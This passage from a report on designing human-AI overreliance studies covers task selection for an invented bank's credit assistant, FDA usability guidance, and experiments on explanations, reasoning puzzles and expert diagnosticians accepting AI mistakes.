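A random sample would almost always leave out rare uses. If a use makes up 1% of requests, four requests drawn at random from the logs will miss it 96% of the time. The team should therefore draw common tasks from the logs and choose rare ones from the top of the severity list.

The study should also report results for the common and rare tasks separately. Suppose participants accept 20% of the mistakes in two common tasks and 60% in two rare ones. The plain average is 40%. If the rare tasks make up 4% of real work and mistakes are equally frequent in all tasks, the weighted average is about 22%. The bank couldn't learn from either average that its analysts miss most of the costly mistakes.

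The team needs several cases for each task, or it repeats the error that Brunswik criticised. It could prepare six sets of accounts for the same task and give each participant one. If the results differ widely between the six, the documents matter a great deal, and the team should be careful about predicting results for another set. The team may need to disguise real documents, since an analyst who recognises a company that later went bankrupt already knows the answer.

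### How medical device makers choose

Medical device manufacturers face a similar choice when they test whether people can use a device safely. FDA's guidance defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all, and it counts compromised medical care as harm. Manufacturers rank all tasks by how severe the possible harm is, and the final test must include every critical one. Rare situations matter too if an error in them could cause serious harm.

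Participants must be representative users. The 2016 text calls for at least 15 from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or would interact with the device differently, so nurses and patients who use the same pump would be two groups. The manufacturer's own employees can't normally take part in the final test.

Fifteen people are enough to discover many problems. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will run into it. But fifteen is far too few to show whether a warning reduces overreliance, which can take hundreds of people per group.

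Most final tests simulate use under realistic conditions but without a real patient. Participants have the instructions available if real users would, but nobody tells them to read them. The test also includes noise, interruptions or other duties if these could affect use. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or more before the test because people forget some of what they learn. They can't think aloud during the final test because people don't do that in actual use, although FDA accepts it in early tests.

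In August, FDA published the current version, again called *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The consultancy Research Collective lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised documentation section and the removal of a sample report. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, adds in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the expectations about critical tasks and representative users are unchanged.

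A companion guidance, in effect since 1 August 2026, covers what manufacturers must show the FDA. They classify each submission into one of three categories. Depending on the category, they submit a short summary, a justification for omitting test results, or a full report that includes the final test. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, FDA staff give the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the user interface, a short summary is enough.

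That rule is weak for overreliance because a new algorithm may make different mistakes, and doctors who had learned to catch the old ones may miss the new ones even if the screen is the same. FDA may also ask for more than the rule requires. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) advises companies to have their test results ready even when they believe they don't have to submit them.

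The device rules also need to require some wrong output before a team can apply them to overreliance. They are mainly about people mishandling a device, which can happen even when the device works perfectly.

### What a simplified task must keep

A study session can't reproduce an analyst's whole week, so the team has to simplify the work. It can safely remove logins, formatting and the parts of the job that come before or after the assistant's output. It has to keep five features, because each affects whether people check that output.

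Participants need the same sources as real users. If the analysts normally have the full 90-page accounts, the study should provide all 90 pages in the usual viewer, with source links only if the product has them. A two-page extract containing the contradicting figure would almost reveal the mistake.

Using the full accounts also makes checking take as long as it does in real work. An analyst may need ten minutes to find a figure in the notes, and she may decide that it isn't worth it. If checking takes ten seconds in the study, more people will do it than would at work.

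Time pressure works in a similar way, because an analyst with three more files waiting has less time for them whenever she stops to check. The team can base a time limit on its logs and give participants other work to do. The limit should still leave enough time to check, because otherwise the team will only learn how people behave when they can't.

Real consequences are the hardest feature to keep in a study task, because nobody loses money on an invented loan. The team could ask each analyst to sign her recommendation and defend it to a senior colleague, as she might have to at work. This would give her a reason to care about the answer, though a weaker one than a real loss.

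Finally, participants must be free to ignore the AI. They should be able to work from the accounts alone, ask the assistant again or discard its text. An instruction such as "use the assistant to write your report" forces everyone to rely on the AI to some extent and hides underreliance.

### Fixed, live and partly scripted output

The team also has to choose between fixed and live output. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, looked back on four of their own studies to see what trouble a model's changing output had caused. Two studies were about voice assistants in cars and two about image tools for designers. They found five recurring challenges:

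- Participants fell back on familiar habits, such as typing a request when they could have sketched it.
- Realism competed with control, since a working model produced delays and surprises while scripted output limited exploration.
- Participants couldn't tell whether the system had understood them, which affected their trust.
- Usability questionnaires picked up the model's errors and delays along with the quality of the interface.
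- Afterwards, the researchers struggled to separate problems with the interface from problems with the model.

They respond with five guidelines: prepare participants for varying output, match the prototype to the goal of the study, make the system's feedback clear, add measures that suit generative AI, and plan for failures. They count eighteen recommendations under these guidelines, although their table lists seventeen. The advice comes from the researchers' notes and experience. They didn't compare different ways of running a study, and none of the four studies measured overreliance.

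Some of the advice would distort a study of overreliance. Preparing participants for unpredictable output may make them more careful than real users, so the introduction should include only what the product tells its users. Park and colleagues also suggest playing down that the system is AI, and in the two car studies they mentioned the language model only at the end. That would be a mistake here unless the product hides it too, since people may rely differently on something they don't know is AI. Their questions after each task, such as "What did you expect the system to do?", are useful but may put people on their guard, so it is safer to save them for the end of the session.

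Showing every participant the same pre-generated output makes their results comparable and lets the team check every claim before the study starts. Suppose the model instead generates a new summary for each of 40 analysts, and 30% of its summaries leave out a certain loan guarantee. Only about 12 analysts will have the chance to overlook the omission, and someone will have to read all 40 summaries to identify them.

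Participants can't ask follow-up questions when a study uses fixed output. With the live assistant, an analyst who feels unsure might ask, "Does this company guarantee anyone else's debts?" The assistant might then find the guarantee and correct itself, or it might confidently repeat that there is none. Fixed output rules out both responses, so it could make overreliance look higher or lower than it is in the real product.

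| | Fixed output | Partly scripted output | Live output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants see | the same text | the same first answer, then live replies | different text |
| When the team knows the mistakes | before the study | before the study for the first answer, afterwards for the replies | afterwards |
| Follow-up questions | none, or only prepared replies | yes | yes |
| Most useful for | comparing two designs | studying how people check | finding mistakes nobody expected |

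A partly scripted session is often the best compromise for a chat product, but researchers have to decide how the assistant will respond when a participant questions the planted mistake. If they instruct it to defend the mistake every time, it may correct itself less often than the real assistant would. They can put the likely questions to the ordinary model many times beforehand, see how often it corrects itself, and check that the study version behaves about the same.

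Park and colleagues describe other ways to limit the variation. In one image study, they restricted the model more for tasks with a set goal than for open-ended ones. In one car study, they added navigation examples to the model's instructions, which reduced its false statements. A team that measures overreliance should be wary of this method, because it would be testing a more reliable assistant than the one it sells. The image study also limited designers to three attempts, which changed how they worked. A low limit on follow-up questions would probably make analysts save them, and so check less.

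If any part of the session is live, the team needs detailed logs. Park and colleagues recommend recording requests, outputs and delays, and labelling events such as "hallucination detected" for analysis. In one car study, separating the sessions with false statements from those without helped them interpret the usability scores. To study overreliance, the team should also label whether each reply repeated the mistake, corrected it or added a new one, and log every source the participant opened.

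### Piloting the tasks

A pilot with a few people can reveal technical problems before they spoil the results. In one of the car studies, this is how Park and colleagues discovered long delays, which they might otherwise have blamed on the design. The FDA accepts a company's own staff as participants at this stage, but warns that people in early tests may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful.

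The team can check whether the task makes participants too careful by comparing the pilot with logs of real use. If real users open a source for one summary in ten and pilot participants do so for eight in ten, the task has made them too careful. Perhaps the instructions mention accuracy, or the session leaves too much time. The team should also ask one or two people to look for the mistake with no time limit. If they can't find it in the material provided, participants don't have a fair chance of finding it either. If the team then changes the task, it should leave the pilot participants out of the final results, because they did a different task.

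### Products that act over many steps

Some products do a whole piece of work before the user sees the result. The bank's assistant might collect five years of accounts, calculate ratios, compare the company with its competitors and draft a credit memo. The analyst may approve a plan at the start, then review the finished memo.

Mistakes add up when a task has many steps. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time, and later steps don't repair earlier errors, about a third of the finished memos will contain at least one error. Mistakes can also be harder to see. If the assistant uses a subsidiary's accounts instead of the whole group's, for example, the later figures will all be consistent with each other, and an analyst who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

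Reviewing a plan and reviewing finished work therefore need separate tasks. The plan might include a sensible step, such as "collect the latest accounts", that the assistant later carries out wrongly. An analyst reviewing the plan can mostly catch only missing steps, such as reading the notes to the accounts. When she reviews the memo, she has to catch a wrong result, possibly an hour after she last thought about the case. A realistic session would give her other work while the assistant runs, since few people sit and watch.

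Fixed output still works for the finished memo, because the team can record one complete run and show it to every participant. It works less well for the plan, because the recorded run no longer follows from the plan if a participant changes it. The team can prepare alternative runs for the most likely changes, or end the task when the participant approves the plan and score only that decision.

Microsoft notes that the risk is higher when the AI can act without giving the user a chance to review. The task for such a product should test whether users notice a problem and step in. It should not include a review screen, because that would add a safeguard the product lacks. Park and colleagues expect such systems to also require studies over longer periods and in real workplaces.

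### From ten uses to four tasks

For the bank's assistant, the first two steps might produce the following list. The figures are invented, like the product.

| Use | Share of requests | Cost of a missed mistake | Likely mistake | How hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise accounts for a first look | 30% | medium | leaves out a weakness | fairly hard |
| 2. Look up one figure | 22% | medium | wrong year or unit | easy |
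| 3. Explain a change since last year | 12% | medium | gives a cause the accounts don't support | hard |
| 4. Draft the financial part of a credit memo | 12% | high | wrong figure or missing risk | fairly hard |
| 5. Compare a company with its competitors | 8% | medium | figures calculated in different ways | hard |
| 6. Shorten the analyst's own text | 7% | low | changes the meaning | easy |
| 7. Explain an accounting term | 4% | low | outdated definition | easy |
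| 8. Check loan covenants | 3% | very high | wrong definition of debt | hard |
| 9. Search the notes for guarantees and lawsuits | 1% | very high | leaves one out | very hard |
| 10. Translate foreign accounts | 1% | high | wrong term or unit | hard |

The team could turn this list into four tasks, with a credit specialist writing the reference answers.

In the **first look**, the analyst reads a summary of a company's accounts, decides whether the bank should take the loan application further and names the main risks. The team chooses this task because it is the most common use. Analysts will naturally ask why profits fell or debt rose, so the task also covers the third use and needs live replies alongside a fixed summary.

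In the credit memo task, the analyst receives a draft of the financial section and edits it until she would sign it. This use is common, and mistakes can be serious because the memo feeds directly into the loan decision. She will also look up figures and shorten text as she edits, so the task covers the second and sixth uses too. The team can count the mistakes that remain in her final version.

In the covenant check, the analyst decides whether a borrower has kept its net debt below 3.5 times its yearly earnings. The assistant reports net debt of €84 million and earnings of €26 million, a ratio of 3.2, and concludes that the borrower is within the limit. But under the loan agreement, €12 million of lease obligations also count as debt, which raises the ratio to 3.7. Covenant checks are rare, but the team picks this task because a mistake would be costly. The task also has an exact right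 answer, and the team can test it with fixed output.

The assistant searches the notes for a company's guarantees and lawsuits and lists them, and the analyst decides whether any of them threatens the loan. In some cases the list leaves out a guarantee for a sister company's debts. The team chooses this task because nothing on the screen looks wrong, and the analyst can find the omission only by reading the notes herself. A random sample of requests would almost certainly have missed such a case.

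The session might take 80 minutes, with 30 for the memo and 15 to 20 for each of the other three tasks. With six sets of accounts per task, the team needs 24 cases, and each analyst sees four. Some of the outputs must be correct, and the team has to decide which mistakes to plant in the rest. If the bank's newest analysts know much less than the others, the team should treat them as a separate user group.

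The four tasks cover uses that make up 87% of requests. Mistakes in explaining accounting terms do little harm, so the team can leave that task out. Competitor comparisons matter more, but specialists may disagree about which companies and figures are comparable, so a reference answer is hard to write. Testing translation would require analysts who can't read the original language. A bank that lends mostly to domestic borrowers can skip it, while one with many foreign borrowers should probably test it in a separate study.

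## Whether findings from simplified tasks hold for real ones

The bank could avoid most of the work of preparing 24 cases and recruiting credit analysts if lay participants on a simplified task missed as many mistakes as its analysts do, or at least if the same mitigation worked best for both. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by changing the task and keeping the rest of the study similar. Most of these studies are about explanations, the reasons shown with an AI system's answer, which many researchers hoped would help people notice mistakes.

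### The same pictures with a different question

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong about 6 of them. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. This is a proxy task, a substitute that researchers often use to test whether people understand a system. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with an explanation.

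People who got explanations saw four photographs of similar meals in one half of the session and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised in the other.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the ingredient list | 38% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was wrong, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was wrong, with the list | 41% | 48% |

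There were only two possible judgements, so people who saw the photographs and were right 63% of the time when the AI was wrong had accepted 37% of its mistakes. With the ingredient list, people accepted 52%. The proxy task did not reveal this difference. Its participants did prefer the photographs, so a team that followed their preference would have picked the better explanation by luck, but it would have picked the worse one if it had asked people after the real decision.

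Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas people judging a meal can skip it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments, and they paid $2 for the first and $5 for the second. Both groups were also online workers with nothing at stake, so the comparison shows how much changing the question can matter but doesn't include a real task.

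Asking participants to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 more people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same possibility in their think-aloud study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 participants predicted incomes and classified biographies. The researchers chose these tasks because lay people could do them in a couple of minutes but not very accurately without AI, and because one used tables and the other text. None of these criteria concerns resemblance to a product, though they are sensible for studying how people reason. Participants overrelied less on the AI when they saw examples of similar cases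 than when they saw scores for how much each feature had influenced the prediction. An earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found the opposite, using a different task and different examples.

### Fraud analysts under more realistic conditions

Even a study with professionals and real data can mislead if its conditions differ from those of their usual work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review online purchases with a retailer's risk model. The analysts decided faster but much less accurately when they saw the model's risk score than when they saw only the purchase details. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

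Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same retailer and the same analysts, using purchases they hadn't seen before. They made seven changes:

| | Earlier study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent purchases | 50% | 15%, as in real work |
| Choices | accept or decline | accept, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
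| Main measure | accuracy | money lost through wrong decisions |
| Conditions | purchase details only, risk score, three kinds of explanation | the same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | only about explanations | comparable in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | none | all three analysts |

The first three changes brought the study closer to the analysts' real work, while the other four made its results easier to interpret. The new measure reflects that some mistakes cost the retailer more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase. When an analyst wrongly declines an honest customer, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. The expected cost is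 0.8 times the value of the purchase (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). On a $100 purchase, a missed fraud therefore costs $300 and a wrongful decline has an expected cost of $80, but both mistakes count equally in an accuracy score.

This time the risk score raised accuracy from 77% to 82% and cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce the money lost, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. The real ones also slowed the analysts down, to between 58 and 67 seconds. With LIME, a common method for generating explanations, the analysts had the highest accuracy, 83%, but lost the most money. That loss was not significantly larger than with the score alone, so the difference may be due to chance, but it shows how the best design can depend on whether a study measures accuracy or money lost.

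The new measure can't explain all of the disagreement with the earlier study, because explanations no longer improved accuracy either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial share of fraud had misled the analysts, who may expect far less of it. This is plausible but unproven, since they changed several things at once and showed the conditions in a fixed order. They also tested only three people and measured the quality of decisions rather than overreliance. Still, the same analysts and explanation methods led to a different conclusion, so recruiting real users isn't enough to make a study realistic.

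Even the repeat was not quite like the analysts' real work. One analyst found it much less stressful because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available, and some analysts apparently checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on the job.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest why an explanation can help with one task and not another. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right, often without being aware of it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In some earlier experiments, the explanations hardly reduced the effort. For example, people who had to estimate the calories in a meal got a list of its ingredients,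 but to check the answer they still had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with online participants solving mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The main explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

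In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no difference in small mazes, which were easy to solve without it, and had no clear effect in medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares. The researchers then replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow. People overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

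The researchers also varied the reward in an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for the line than for the written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

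A simple inequality shows what this account predicts for real work. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the mistake, L the cost of the mistake to the user, and C the cost of checking. A user who weighs these things up will check when

e × d × L > C

Take an analyst at the invented bank. Suppose 5% of outputs contain a serious mistake, a check reveals it 80% of the time, and each missed mistake costs her two hours of extra work. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes of her time. The bank considers adding links from each claim to the page it came from:

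| What she would check | Time without links | Time with links | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 2 minutes | 1 minute | yes, in both cases |
| The reason profits fell | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | only with links |
| A comparison over ten years | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | no, in both cases |

Researchers who tested only the first task, or only the third, would conclude that the links are useless. A mitigation that makes checking easier reduces overreliance only if it makes checking worth the effort to the user. This may be why the written directions failed in the largest mazes.

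The inequality also shows why a study can misjudge how often people check. If half of the outputs in the study are wrong and the analyst realises this, a check is worth 48 minutes to her, and she will check everything in the table. If a missed mistake costs her only a small bonus, she may check less than she would at work. These distortions have opposite effects, so a team can't assume that a simplified study always exaggerates overreliance or always understates it. A bad loan also costs the bank more than two hours of an analyst's time, so she may check a sensible amount from her own point of view but too little for the bank.

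The fraud study fits this account fairly well. The explanations listed the six features that most influenced the risk score, but the analysts still had to look through the purchase to see whether the list made sense. In the interviews, they asked for explanations they could easily check against other data.

Checking an answer in the maze experiments is still very different from checking the output of a generative product. Anyone who followed the line could see whether the answer was wrong, while a link in a summary may lead to a page that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold when stakes are high or when a task has no single correct answer. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes, which would make checking feel like less effort.

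### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

More recent work uses a real chatbot, but still on simplified tasks. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest, always with a short justification. The preprint reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total, including a small additional online sample.

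In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 80% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

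The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants didn't give an answer before consulting the chatbot, so the figure includes some who would have made the same tempting mistake alone. The fall in accuracy of about 14 percentage points, from 46% to 32%, is a better estimate of the harm. It covers all puzzles where a wrong chatbot answer was available, including those where participants never asked the chatbot.

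Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberate delegation, such as using a calculator. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead describe overreliance as a strategic choice. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, gives that view some support. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. Rewards and feedback also made people slightly more likely to follow correct answers, so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of everything the chatbot said.

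But the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback, which may have taught participants that the chatbot was often wrong. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers. The 20 cents may have been too little to make them think harder, or many of them may never have weighed the reward against the effort.

The second experiment is also inconclusive on this question. People followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 75% without it. Having less time to think might have made them follow the chatbot more, but the limit also left them less time to consult it.

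Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. They are good evidence that many people will accept a confident wrong answer even when they could find the mistake by thinking it through. The bank can't use them to predict how many mistakes its analysts will miss. A product that was wrong half the time would probably not stay in use for long, and many of its mistakes would be less tempting than those in the study. The analysts can check a summary against the accounts, whereas the participants had only their own reasoning. Real work also usually lacks instant feedback, and an analyst who overlooks a guarantee may find out only years later, when the borrower fails to pay.

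### Which findings carry over

Rates of overreliance don't carry over from one task to another. People accepted 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles they asked about, 37% or 52% of the wrong judgements about meals, and none of the wrong routes when the line turned blue. Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors accepted only about a quarter of misdiagnoses even when their trust was high. The researchers didn't all count overreliance in the same way, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. A figure from one of these tasks therefore can't be used to predict how often people will accept mistakes in a summary of company accounts.

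The ranking of mitigations on a simplified task is also an unreliable guide to their ranking on a real one, though the evidence for this is limited. In the experiments with meals, people's preference reversed, but not how many mistakes they accepted. In the mazes, an explanation that worked on a hard task had no effect on an easy one. In the fraud studies, a benefit disappeared when conditions became more realistic. These results give good reason to think that a mitigation's advantage can disappear on another task, but less reason to think that it will often become a disadvantage. The wider literature is also mixed: Raees and Papangelis classify the effect of the mitigations they reviewed as positive in 7 studies, negative in 5 and not explicit in 6. Those studies differed in both mitigation and task, so the task may not be the main reason for the mixed results.

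The direction of some effects is more likely to carry over. In the mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier. In both the mazes and the puzzles, they accepted fewer when they had more to gain, although feedback may explain part of this second result. The underlying mechanism is also plausible in professional work, where time is short and mistakes have consequences. But none of these experiments tested it there, and professionals may have other reasons to check, such as a duty to a patient.

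A team can therefore use simplified tasks to learn whether people notice a warning, understand it and know how to act on it. If it wants to compare mitigations this way, it should first measure how long a check takes in real work, then build a task in which checking takes about as long. It should test the designs on representative tasks before making the final choice between them.

### A paired study that could settle it

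To find out directly whether a result carries over, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to a simplified task or a real one and test the same mitigation on both. A travel planner would suit this study because its real users are lay people, so differences in expertise couldn't be mistaken for differences between tasks.

The researchers could recruit customers who are about to plan a trip and divide them into four groups. Two groups would plan their own trips, and the other two would review a prepared itinerary for an invented traveller. Only one group in each pair would have source links. Everyone would see the same kinds of planted mistakes, such as wrong opening hours, at the same rate, and the researchers would correct them before anyone booked.

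This is a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of two or more features. The important result is whether the links help equally in both tasks. Suppose they reduce overreliance from 40% to 30% for the prepared itinerary but leave it at 40% for people's own trips. If each person sees one mistake, the study needs about 730 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the links' effect differs between tasks. The total is roughly 2,900 people, about four times as many as a test of the links on one task.

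If the results differ, follow-up experiments should change one feature at a time, such as the stakes, the time a check takes or the share of wrong outputs. The repeat of the fraud study changed several features at once, so it couldn't show which one caused the difference. A single paired study would also cover only travel planning and source links. To learn whether simplified tasks are generally a reliable way to choose a mitigation, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several mitigations and products, and publish the results from the simplified tasks as predictions before testing the real ones.

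## Whether experts rely on AI differently from other people

The invented bank could test its assistant much faster with finance students than with its own credit analysts, who have little time to spare. This would be safe if students accepted roughly the same mistakes from the assistant as analysts do, and there are plausible arguments for and against this.

Experts may rely less on AI because they can spot its mistakes. Microsoft treats lack of domain expertise as a risk factor in its framework and reminds teams that novices may not know enough to find a mistake even with sources and explanations. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* cites research in which experts recalled relevant knowledge faster than novices, ignored irrelevant information more effectively and made fewer errors.

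But experts may also defer to AI. They see many outputs a day, and someone who has found a tool right a hundred times has some reason to skim the next answer. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also lists findings that clinicians can be as overconfident and as prone to automation bias as anyone else. Automation bias is the medical literature's usual term for uncritically accepting automated advice. Microsoft's example of overreliance that leads to severe harm is also about doctors.

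### Three things that expertise can change

Expertise can affect how accurate people are without AI, how well they detect the AI's mistakes, and how willing they are to overrule it. A single overreliance score does not separate these effects.

Suppose an expert notices 80% of an assistant's mistakes but overrules it in only half of those cases, perhaps because she would have to justify her decision to a manager. She rejects 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the wrong outputs and accepts 60%. A student notices only 40% of the mistakes but overrules the assistant every time, so he also accepts 60%. Now the team adds a warning that helps both of them notice 90% of the mistakes:

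| | Expert | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes noticed | 80% | 40% |
| Overruled when noticed | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs accepted with the warning | 55% | 10% |

The expert mainly needs an easier way to disagree with the assistant, which the warning doesn't give her. A team that tested the warning only on students would miss this and think it had nearly solved overreliance.

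Accuracy without AI matters because an expert who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and an expert who accepts it might have made the same mistake without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. The doctors saw an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in others the assistant ran in the background without showing them anything.

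Doctors included the right diagnosis among the up to three they submitted in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they couldn't. When the assistant was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. About 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore probably have happened even if the doctors hadn't seen them. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (P = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, although the researchers published their data and code.

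Lay people would rarely reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI by themselves, so nearly all of their agreement with it would come from relying on it. Counting every wrong output that participants accept may therefore make experts look more reliant than they are.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted mistakes in the recommendations for three of the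 six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted mistakes, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, an adjusted difference of about 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the planted mistakes lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37.

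The course evidently didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice. But no group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the planted mistakes made the physicians perform worse than they would have alone or only deprived them of useful help.

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), did include such a comparison. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11.

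In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases again contained planted mistakes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians may have known enough to find the mistakes but needed a reason to look. They may also have trusted the traffic light, which would mean they relied on three other AI systems instead of ChatGPT.

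Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used natural mistakes. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience and gave each of them 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. The radiologists typed their diagnoses freely. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

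| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how results differed depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

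Similarly qualified radiologists followed between about a quarter and four fifths of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, depending on the format. Part of this range may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. The figures also include wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have reached alone. Still, they show that no single rate describes how often experts accept AI mistakes, even for one profession and one model. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so a radiologist who always followed it would have done better than average while accepting every mistake.

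### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other professional who routinely works with tissue samples.

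The participants first made all 20 estimates alone. After at least two weeks, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Their average distance from the correct percentage, in percentage points, was:

| | Without AI | With AI |
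|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

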